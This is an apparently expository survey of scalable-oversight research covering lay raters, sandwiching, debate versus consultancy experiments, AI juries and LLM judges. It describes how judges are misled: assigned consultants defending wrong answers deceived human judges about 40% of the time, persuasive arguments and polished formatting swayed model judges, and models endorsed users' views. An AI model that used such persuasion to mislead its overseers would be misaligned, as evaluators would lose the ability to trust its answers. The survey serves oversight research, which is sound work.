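Laypeople may notice more if someone tells them what to look for. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested this on emotional support. They had GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It replied to each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

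The researchers worked with a clinical psychologist to list nine behaviours for raters to mark as present or absent, with a strength score for each one present. The behaviours fall into three groups: *Soothe* (offering comfort), *Reframe* (offering another way to see the situation) and *Endorse* (agreeing with the user's account of what happened or who is to blame). Suppose a user writes that a friend who didn't call back must despise her. Replying "It makes sense that you feel hurt" soothes her, while "She clearly has no respect for you" endorses her interpretation, which may be wrong.

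Two clinically trained annotators rated 60 replies. Ninety-four laypeople rated those and 30 more, with about three people per reply. The first three rows of the table show agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. These figures are forms of kappa that give credit for near misses, except that agreement between lay raters is calculated with a similar measure. The last three rows compare the lay majority's ratings with the clinical annotators' ratings in cases where both annotators agreed.

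| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist and the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| One lay rater and another | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Average lay rating and average specialist rating | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Behaviours present that the lay majority caught | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Behaviours absent that the lay majority marked absent | 59% | 80% | 86% |
| J | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

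Chi and colleagues emphasize that laypeople missed 40% of the endorsement, but the laypeople also seldom reported endorsement that wasn't there, and their J is practically the same for all three groups of behaviour. They seem to have been more reluctant to call something endorsement, but no worse at distinguishing cases with it from cases without it. There were only 30 confirmed instances of endorsement, and excluding cases on which the specialists disagreed probably makes the lay raters look better than they were.

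Individual lay raters hardly agreed with one another about endorsement, but their average agreed with the specialists' average about as well as the two specialists agreed with each other. This comparison somewhat favours the laypeople, because averaging removes noise from both the lay and the specialist ratings.

The lay raters also scored each reply's overall helpfulness from 0 to 4. Replies in the friend's role averaged 2.87 and those in the therapist's role 2.78, although across some 9,000 replies the friend endorsed more and reframed less. Asking only "Was this helpful?" would have missed that difference. With specific questions, the lay raters recovered part of what the specialists saw, which modestly supports breaking an evaluation into parts. But the list of questions came from specialists, so the lay raters were still relying on domain knowledge.

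### Questioning the model

When no specialist has written a list, the evaluator might get the missing knowledge from the model she is evaluating. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way of testing this, known as *sandwiching*. The experimenter picks a task on which a model knows more than most people but performs worse than specialists. Non-experts try to get good work out of the model without help from specialists or their writings, and specialists then mark the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make GPT-3 give sound medical advice without consulting a clinician or a medical text. They are in the position everyone would be in with a model that outperformed all human specialists, except that specialists can still catch their mistakes.

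Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and the study used known answers instead of specialists. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which nobody could tell them in real use.

The experiment used two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and participants had five minutes. Four people answered 100 questions from each set, with these results:

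| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, reasoning step by step, best of 20 attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts (MMLU) or unhurried readers (QuALITY) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model clearly outperformed both the model alone and their own unaided scores. Bowman and colleagues had excluded one more participant from each group because these two scored 84% and 89% without help, and so knew or read too much to stand in for non-experts. That choice is defensible, but it removed the people the model was least likely to help.

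On MMLU, several participants said they asked the model for facts and definitions before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't bias them. They also asked the model about each option in a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, to see whether it contradicted itself. On QuALITY, participants said they asked for a quotation and then searched the story for it.

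Cross-examination works only if the model is inconsistent. One MMLU question asked which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment, and the right answer was authoritarian leadership. In three fresh conversations, the model described democratic leadership favourably, then named it as the most productive style, then rejected the authoritarian option outright. The participant chose democratic leadership. When the four participants' combined vote on an MMLU question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

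### Knowing some answers and accepting the rest

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and compared the conversations that led to right and wrong answers. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got a question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and they did best on questions where they sent none. When the experiment was repeated with a stronger model, the gap was wider, with 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones. If questioning the model exposed its errors, more questioning should have helped. This pattern led Recchia and colleagues to suspect that participants used the strategy described earlier, answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

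Simple arithmetic shows how much this could explain. Suppose participants knew the answers to some MMLU questions and guessed among four options on the rest. To score 57.2% alone, they must have known about 43%. If they then accepted the model's answers to the other 57%, and it got 57.2% of those right, they would score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%.

They actually scored 75.4%, so the entire gain could have occurred without anyone catching an error. The estimate is rough because questions that people can't answer may also be harder for a model, which would lower it, while participants who got the model to reason step by step would have raised it.

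The message counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because hard questions tend to lead to both long conversations and wrong answers. Questioning could have helped on the hard questions even if it was most common where people failed.

If people did mostly defer to the model, the MMLU result is weak evidence about overseeing stronger models, because deferring has no benefit once the model's knowledge covers everything its users know.

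The QuALITY result needs another explanation. Nobody knew the stories beforehand, and participants who worked alone spent their five minutes skimming, which would have left no time to consult a model as well. The number of messages was also the same for right and wrong answers, at 4.5. Participants probably checked the model's claims, because they had the full text and could search it for a quotation. They lacked time, which is easier to make up for than domain knowledge.

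### Twenty minutes of research

The main experiment by Recchia and colleagues used subjects that few participants would know, and let them look things up. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. The procedure was as follows:

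1. The participant gave the probability that each answer was right.
2. She read an answer from GPT-4, with its reasoning, and revised her probabilities. The instructions described these answers as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In fact, 75% were correct.
3. She searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave her final probabilities.

Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. This resembles question-generation metrics, except that a person looks up the answers. In one Lojban item, participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two options that differed only in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4's top-priority questions were about what each word meant, which anyone can look up in a dictionary. A low-priority question was whether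 idiom or nuance might affect the translation, which a dictionary is much less likely to settle.

The research questions didn't help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Both groups fell just short of the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. The spread of scores suggests that the true effect on these 48 items was between a loss of three percentage points and a gain of one.

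Among the first 67 participants, those with the research questions did slightly worse than the others (72% against 74%). The gap disappeared in a second group, after the researchers added a bonus for each correct answer and relaxed the time rules. The second group was small, so the change may be due to chance.

Part of the problem was the quality of the research questions. Specialists reviewed the questions that accompanied GPT-4's 12 wrong answers and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the questions GPT-4 had labelled high priority, the figure was 55%. Every set of six contained at least one useful question, but participants had no way to tell which. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model might write better questions.

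The research questions made participants move less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but did not change how far they moved towards it when it was wrong.

### Growing surer of a wrong answer

Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after 20 minutes of research. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency of people to look for and favour information that fits their existing beliefs. They distinguish it from *automation bias*, the tendency to assume a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it.

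The participants' notes show signs of both. One person who backed a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another understood parts of a legal question but couldn't reach a conclusion, so they went with the AI because it was usually right.

After their research, however, participants had moved clearly further towards GPT-4's answers when these were right than when they were wrong, so what they found helped them somewhat to tell the two apart.

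Growing surer of a wrong answer isn't proof of bias either. Suppose every answer rests on six claims, all of them true if the answer is right and one of them false if it is wrong. A participant has time to check three, chosen at random, and would recognize a false one. Half of the wrong answers will pass this test. If she starts out 75% confident and finds nothing amiss, her confidence should rise to

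0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 86%.

A non-expert who checks some of an answer's claims and finds them correct is right to become more confident in the whole answer. But this also makes her more confident in a wrong answer when she happens not to check the flawed part. Bias would make this worse by steering her towards the claims most likely to hold up, or by making her give each confirmation too much weight.

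The two causes need different remedies. Warnings and training might reduce a bias, but participants whose searches rarely find the flaw need better searches. The specialists' verdict on the research questions suggests that weak searches were a large part of the problem, but the experiment can't separate the two causes because it didn't measure how far confidence should have risen.

Recchia and colleagues tested one simple form of help, on two-option questions, with paid participants whose effort may have varied. They say their result reveals little about the prospects of overseeing advanced AI in general, or about stronger methods such as multi-round debate. They also expect less bias where the evaluation is easier, for example because the judges are experts. Sixteen participants reported professional experience or training in medicine and 10 in law, so a few were not strictly non-experts.

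The result fits a wider pattern. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than that when the people were better than the AI, and worse when the AI was better, as when a non-expert checks specialist work. When the reviewers looked separately at the most recent experiments, from 2022 and 2023, they did not find the average loss.

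### Searching before seeing an answer

Recchia and colleagues also gave the 48 questions to ten people who had the web but not GPT-4's answers. They scored 73%, the same as people who had both. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. Two others scored 50% and 58%, close to guessing.

Access to GPT-4's answers therefore seems to have pulled people towards GPT-4's own score. The scores of the ten had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 for participants who saw the answers without research questions. This probably helped weak researchers and hurt strong ones.

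This is the most encouraging result for laypeople in the experiment. Someone who can reach the right answer 90% of the time unaided can mark a model's two-option answers with the same accuracy by working out her own answer first and comparing. She would catch most of the errors that participants in the main experiment missed. But ten people is a very small sample, the researchers did not assign them at random, and it is easy to find two high scorers after the fact. The evaluator also has to solve the whole problem herself, so she loses the usual advantage of checking an answer over producing one. She may be able to do this for a choice between two options but not for a treatment plan.

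The researchers tried to teach the skill of the two top scorers to a newer model, GPT-4o, by converting screen recordings of 72 searches into text and training the model on that text. Its answers were no more accurate than when it was simply asked the question. Accuracy also didn't improve over simply asking when a model broke its answer into facts and a version of SAFE checked each one through Google.

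### Arguments for both answers

A participant who reads one confident answer has to think of the objections herself. In their preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues supplied objections to half the participants, who read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer, before questioning it. As described earlier, the 192 participants were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. Each participant answered four questions, one of which the model had got wrong when asked directly.

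Those who had read both arguments scored 73%, and the others scored 69%. The planned tests showed no reliable overall benefit, but an additional analysis showed that the arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, with no sign of a loss on the others. That analysis was not planned in advance, so it needs repeating. The arguments also made people less sure of the model's answers in general, which made their probability estimates less accurate because the model was usually right.

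Across both groups, participants overcame the model's wrong answer in 72 of 192 cases. Together with the overall score, this means they accepted about 82% of its right answers and 62% of its wrong ones, for a J of about 0.2. Part of this J came from what they already knew. Someone who ignored the model and was right 55% of the time, as participants were at the start, would have a J of 0.1.

The researchers read all 72 conversations to find out what had worked. In 20 of them, the model had given the right answer this time, so the participant had no error to catch. In 40, the participant had gotten the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. The remaining 12 included slips and lucky guesses. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception. Reading an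 argument for each side doesn't depend on the model contradicting itself, but in this experiment neither argument rebutted the other, so participants had to find the weak points in both themselves.

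## Non-experts and weaker models judging a debate

The two sides in a debate reply to each other, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, unlike in the paired arguments Recchia and colleagues supplied. Some researchers have trained models to win debates, but many experiments on whether debate helps a judge have used people or existing models as debaters.

### What the judge has to do

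*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* set a pattern that later experiments have largely followed. Two debaters have read a short story and the judge has not. There is a question about the story with two possible answers, and chance decides which debater defends which. The debate then runs as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and gives a probability for each answer.
2. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's. A statement can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. Highlighting shows the judge which quotations are genuine.
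3. The judge comments, asks questions and revises the probabilities, which the debaters can see.
4. One debater replies, then the other.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the judge ends the debate and submits her final probabilities.

Judges compete for the best average score. The score for one debate is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the judge's final probability for the right answer and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. Answering "50%" at once scores −1, and near-certainty in the right answer scores close to 0. Without the penalty for length, a judge could continue the debate until the debaters had quoted the whole story.

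In a debate, the judge has only two tasks, both generic: comparing two arguments and checking the point on which they disagree. Suppose one debater says that a captain in a story left his ship willingly, and the other quotes a line in which the crew lock him out. The judge can ignore the rest of the story and decide what that line means.

The usual control is consultancy, in which one expert argues for an answer assigned at random. The consultant gets twice as much space as each debater, so the judge reads as much per round as in a debate. The researchers chose this control to imitate the worst case of training a model on human approval, in which raters can't distinguish true answers from convincing ones. But this control is easy to beat because the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time, so it is also important to know how well the judge does alone.

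### Judges who lack only the text

In that New York University experiment, 19 people took turns as debaters and judges, 12 of them students from the university's debating team. The stories were fictional, so the judges almost always started with close to 50% confidence in either answer. They were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates also took fewer rounds (2.7 against 4.0) and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

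Dishonest consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. Among debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46%, and the judge had missed a clear argument in 38%. In a quarter of them, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could reply to a lie.

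Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were then right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as the human experts had, and it seldom engaged with its opponent's points. It was also bad at lying. In consultancies, judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), so an opponent in a debate had few successful lies to expose.

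In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better debates from a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the system kept the most persuasive one. The judges again could not read the story.

| Judges | Alone | With a consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

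The effect of persuasiveness perhaps matters more than these scores. As debaters became more persuasive, the judge became more accurate, because persuasion helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. But the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Training a model on people's approval tends to make it more persuasive, so this result favours debate over consultancy.

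A model that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time. Someone who simply accepted such a model's answers would probably have outscored every group of judges in the table. Debate is worth using only when nobody can count on the model to answer honestly.

### When nothing is hidden

The judges in these experiments needed a fact from a text, and the debaters could show it to them in a quotation the judges knew was genuine. Kenton and colleagues tested debate without this advantage on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. As described earlier, debate helped little or not at all when nothing was hidden from the judges.

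When no information was hidden from the judge, the effect of debate depended on the judge model. GPT-3.5 was more accurate after a debate than when judging alone, while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable difference. Debate made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate, probably because it couldn't follow the arguments. It also reduced the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose debaters were copies of the same model and had no knowledge it lacked. Debate still led to higher accuracy than consultancy across these tasks, so outperforming consultancy is weak evidence that debate improves on judging alone.

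Kenton and colleagues also tried *open debate*, in which one debater defends the answer it would have chosen and the other opposes it. Judges rejected many more wrong answers in open debate than in open consultancy, and slightly more right ones. Their Youden's J was therefore higher in open debate, and a model trained on their verdicts would get less reward for its mistakes. Where no article was hidden, overall accuracy was about the same in both.

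The results may be weak partly because developers train models to answer questions but rarely to judge arguments. Kenton and colleagues suggested training judges for the task and repeating the experiments with people.

### Ten unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues tested people using debates about ten little-known developments, including nuclear fusion, exascale computers and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, each with one true and one false.

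One pair concerns American policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and then lost interest because such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the false one.

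The experiment used this link between general and specific beliefs. Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as that supersonic aircraft exist and that they do not. Carro and colleagues call those who chose correctly *grounded* and the rest *erroneous*. Participants then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some participants next read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Others questioned a single copy that was defending one of the statements. No one was allowed to look anything up.

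Carro and colleagues wanted roughly equal numbers of grounded and erroneous judges, because well-informed people have little room to improve and misinformed people have little room to get worse. When one group was too large, they removed some of its members at random. Debate had 47 grounded and 45 erroneous judges, but consultancy was less balanced, with 48 and 32.

The study collected 507 human judgments in all. These are the results for ordinary debate and consultancy:

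| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Wrong choices corrected | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right choices abandoned | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

Debate corrected 35% of people's wrong choices and overturned 11% of their right ones. Consultancy changed about 40% of both the wrong and the right choices. It also raised people's confidence more than debate did.

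### What 57.6% is worth

The judges' final accuracy, 53 out of 92, isn't clearly better than guessing. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time on these questions and would get at least 53 right in about 9% of attempts. The judges' accuracy corresponds to a J of only 0.15.

The improvement in accuracy is better established than the final level. The debate group started below the study-wide average of 48.5% correct, so some of its rise could be a recovery from an unlucky start. But of the 23 people who changed their minds, 19 moved to the right answer and four to the wrong one, whereas random changes would have moved about 14 to the right answer and nine to the wrong one.

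The average also depends on the mix of judges. Debate raised accuracy from 61.7% to 70.2% among grounded judges and from 20.0% to 44.4% among erroneous (misinformed) judges. The erroneous judges gained more but were still wrong more often than right, so a sample with fewer of them would have had a higher average even if no individual judge did better.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, chose the right statement 86% of the time without a debate. As with the stories, a person who could trust a model would do better to ask it directly.

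The judges' inability to check facts may explain why the gain was not larger. In one debate on supersonic flight, the first debater says that Concorde entered service in 1976, and the second replies that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A quick search could have settled this, but the judges had no search engine or verified quotations. They could only compare the arguments for coherence and detail.

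When 89 participants read a debate about one statement and then judged a different one on the same topic, 58.4% were right, which was not reliably above chance. Participants who were more confident after a debate were right more often. Among all those who had read a debate, including those who later joined a group discussion, 61.3% were right, compared with three-quarters of the about 28% who were at least 85% confident.

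The statements have weaknesses as a test of specialist work. Carro and colleagues wrote them without having domain experts check them, and they are difficult because the facts are unfamiliar. A layperson who can use a debate to decide whether a technology exists may still be unable to follow one about a long chain of reasoning.

### Subjects on which people have opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong views. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued the cases and could cite scientific sources.

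Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups, so strong opinions did not prevent people from learning from it.

The 15.2-point improvement that the paper's abstract reports for people with mainstream views is the difference between their scores after debates (71.1%) and after consultancies (55.9%). About half of that difference arose because consultancy lowered their scores. When a judge from either group was initially right and a consultant argued for a wrong answer, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time.

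### Juries

Because single judges are so unreliable, several researchers have tried combining them. Carro and colleagues took people who had separately read the same debate and retrospectively sorted them into 72 groups of three. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence made a difference to only two groups, raising the figures to 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% afterwards, the highest final score for people in the study.

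Part of this larger gain is simple arithmetic. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If three people judge independently and each is right with probability *p*, their majority vote is right 61% of the time when *p* = 57.6% and 37% of the time when *p* = 41.3%. Voting moves a score further from 50%, whether it starts above or below. The 216 people in these groups improved by 13 points on average, while their group verdicts improved by 19.

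After the debate, the weighted vote was right only 44.4% of the time in groups where most members had started with the wrong general belief, compared with 86.1% in the other groups.

In another condition, two to four people who had read a debate discussed it for up to ten minutes. The discussion did not measurably improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

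Discussion could reduce accuracy when the jurors were copies of one AI model. Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general belief, then had them judge debates in panels of three. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When agreement was not required, jurors in the minority changed their answers more often than those in the majority (25% against 8%), and they abandoned correct answers at least as readily as incorrect ones. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three.

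Panels of seven that mixed different models did improve with discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Their members also had different personas, so either the models or the personas could explain the gain. The problem with identical jurors is probably that they make the same errors. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) cites work by Kohli showing that a panel of AI judges is equivalent to far fewer independent voters than it has members. *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, also found little benefit in having them argue. Its best panel reached 87.0% after discussion, below the best single judge's 89.6%.

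### AI judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues also had single models judge the debates without any instruction about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
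| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically reliable. The larger models had probably seen the facts in training, so a debate could teach them little but still exposed them to a skilled argument for a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse after a consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%.

The small models had a more basic problem with the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. A judge this sensitive to order is hardly comparing the arguments. Presenting each debate in both orders makes the bias visible but doesn't correct it.

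People had more to gain than these models because they knew less at the start. All of these models except Gemma still finished with higher scores than the people did, so the results don't show that people are better judges.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

Code and logic puzzles allow a cleaner test, because a computer can check whether an answer is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. A copy of the same model, acting as critic, chose whether to agree and explained why. A weaker model then accepted or rejected the answer.

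The control was open consultancy without a critic. Nobody had to argue for something they had judged to be false, so this comparison is fairer to consultancy than the earlier ones were. The table gives the gain in macro-F1 from adding a critic. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in points | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
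|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The three large gains are statistically reliable, although the one for code shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The gains came mainly from judges rejecting more wrong answers. Their false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while false rejections hardly changed.

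Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, but two of the five pairs didn't benefit from debate, so that advantage isn't enough. In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less once it had a critic to listen to. Because both conditions failed in the same pairs, and there were only five pairs, the experiment can't show how much each condition matters.

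*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) gives an example of how little a judge may need to do. The task was to build a tree (a branching diagram) of *n* points in which the sizes of all subtrees add up to a given number *s*. The proposed program treated the task as impossible only if *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge ran through the supplied examples and accepted the program.

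The critic objected that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1 and offered *n* = 3, *s* = 3 as a counterexample. Three points can form only two such trees. In a chain, the subtree sizes are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. If two points hang from the third, the sizes are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. A total of 3 is therefore impossible, yet the program would attempt it. A non-expert can check this by drawing the trees, and the judge confirmed it and rejected the program.

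In another case the critic correctly warned that a program would fail for *n* = 0, which left the judge only one line of arithmetic to check. The judge drew up a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case, though the code contained no such case, and dismissed the objection with high confidence.

Later rounds made almost no difference in the three successful pairs. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as those who saw the full debate. Kenton and colleagues had also found no benefit from extra rounds. Extra rounds may matter more for weaker judges or trained debaters, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found when training models with debate.

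If the useful part of a debate is a single checkable objection, the models may not need to compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models cooperated to identify where they disagreed and examine the evidence. Non-expert model judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate.

### What separates the successes from the failures

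The conditions that Elasky and colleagues propose also fit the results of most of the other experiments, although the researchers warn against applying them directly to debates with assigned sides. Debate worked best when only the debaters could read the story, because they knew far more than the judge and she could trust their quotations. It failed when Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself, which had no advantage over it, and when small models could not weigh the arguments. Carro and colleagues' human judges fall between these cases. These judges knew much less than the debaters but could not check the disputed facts, and debate raised their accuracy to only slightly above chance.

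For specialist work, the outcome therefore depends on the kind of objection the critic raises. In the nitrofurantoin example, an outsider could look up a critic's claim that poor kidney function rules out the drug. If the critic instead says that the guideline was never meant for someone with this combination of conditions, and the proposer disagrees, the debate has reached the right question, but answering it takes medical judgment that the outsider lacks.

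## AI judges in expert fields, with and without reference answers and rubrics

Someone without medical expertise can use a language model to judge medical answers. The model has been trained on far more medical text than she will ever read. Researchers call a model used this way an *LLM judge*. It can grade answers using only what it learned in training. A specialist can also give it some of her own knowledge first, as a *reference answer*, a correct answer to compare against, or a *rubric*, a list of criteria to grade by.

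### Marking alone

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 as a judge with ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The researchers wrote 25 requests for advice in each field and had two OpenAI models answer them. GPT-4, the specialists and ten members of the public per field then chose the better answer in each pair.

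| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and specialists | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as a specialist, and specialists | 68% | 64% |
| One specialist and another | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and the public | 80% | 80% |

Assuming two people choosing at random would agree half the time, kappa is 0.28 and 0.20 between the judge and the specialists, and 0.50 and 0.44 among the specialists. The judge agreed with the specialists less than they agreed with each other, but the specialists often disagreed too.

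The judge agreed most with the public. Szymanski and colleagues suspect this is because developers tune their models mainly on laypeople's ratings. The evidence is thin, though. The judge's percentages are all multiples of four, as they would be if each were based on 25 questions. If so, telling the judge to act as a specialist changed the result on just one question in each field, and the judge agreed with the public on only four or five more questions than with the specialists.

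In their written explanations, the experts pointed out the kinds of faults that GPT-4 often missed. One dietitian objected that an answer failed to stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it gave a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations mostly repeated details from the request or the answer. The model also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas some psychologists worried that too much information would alarm a client.

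Newer models know more than GPT-4, but even Claude Opus 5.5 reached a kappa of only 0.56 on the solar-cell questions described earlier when it had no answer key.

A judge's accuracy seems to depend heavily on what it knows about the particular question. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) compared model judges' grades with experts' grades on the same answers, including answers to finance questions. The judges agreed with the experts less on questions the judges could not answer correctly themselves. This is a problem for using a weak model to check a strong one, because the strong model is most useful on the questions the weak model cannot answer.

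A judge can also reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason and still get credit. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), by Recchia and colleagues, allows a stricter test. It collects long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Specialists either confirmed the reasoning in each answer or marked where it goes wrong, so researchers can check whether a judge found the actual flaw. Models' results varied widely, and specialists outperformed even the best model on some tasks. Recchia and colleagues suggest using models that do badly on a subject as the non-expert judges in experiments on debate and similar methods.

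### Judges that agree with one another

Expert marks are expensive, so developers may check one LLM judge against another instead. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, tested how meaningful such agreement is. Three judges from different companies scored the responses of 32 models to 100 writing tasks, at 11 randomness settings, for a total of 105,600 evaluations. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but agreed less on individual responses, where the correlation was only 0.72.

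One task was to write an investment pitch for an education company in China after 2021. The response projected rapid growth from after-school tutoring, even though China had banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren in 2021. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3. Both praised its formatting, professional tone and confidently stated figures, and neither mentioned the ban.

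Song and colleagues then had the judges write down what they knew about the subject, list their likely biases and draw up their own rubrics before scoring. Claude cited the ban and lowered its score to 6.5, and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9. Claude must have had the relevant knowledge from the start without applying it, so a judge can know a subject and still score like a layperson impressed by the layout.

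This procedure reduced agreement between the judges in all ten conditions tested. For responses by DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.43. Song and colleagues conclude that the judges had agreed earlier largely because they attended to the same surface features, such as fluency and formatting. But judges who write their own rubrics measure slightly different things, so agreement could fall even if the original scores had been sound.

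Two other results support their conclusion better. Agreement rose in education and academic writing, where professionals share settled standards, and fell slightly in literature. Giving judges with separate rubrics the same heading names, and nothing else in common, restored 62% of the total agreement. Much of the agreement between two judges may therefore come from using the same headings.

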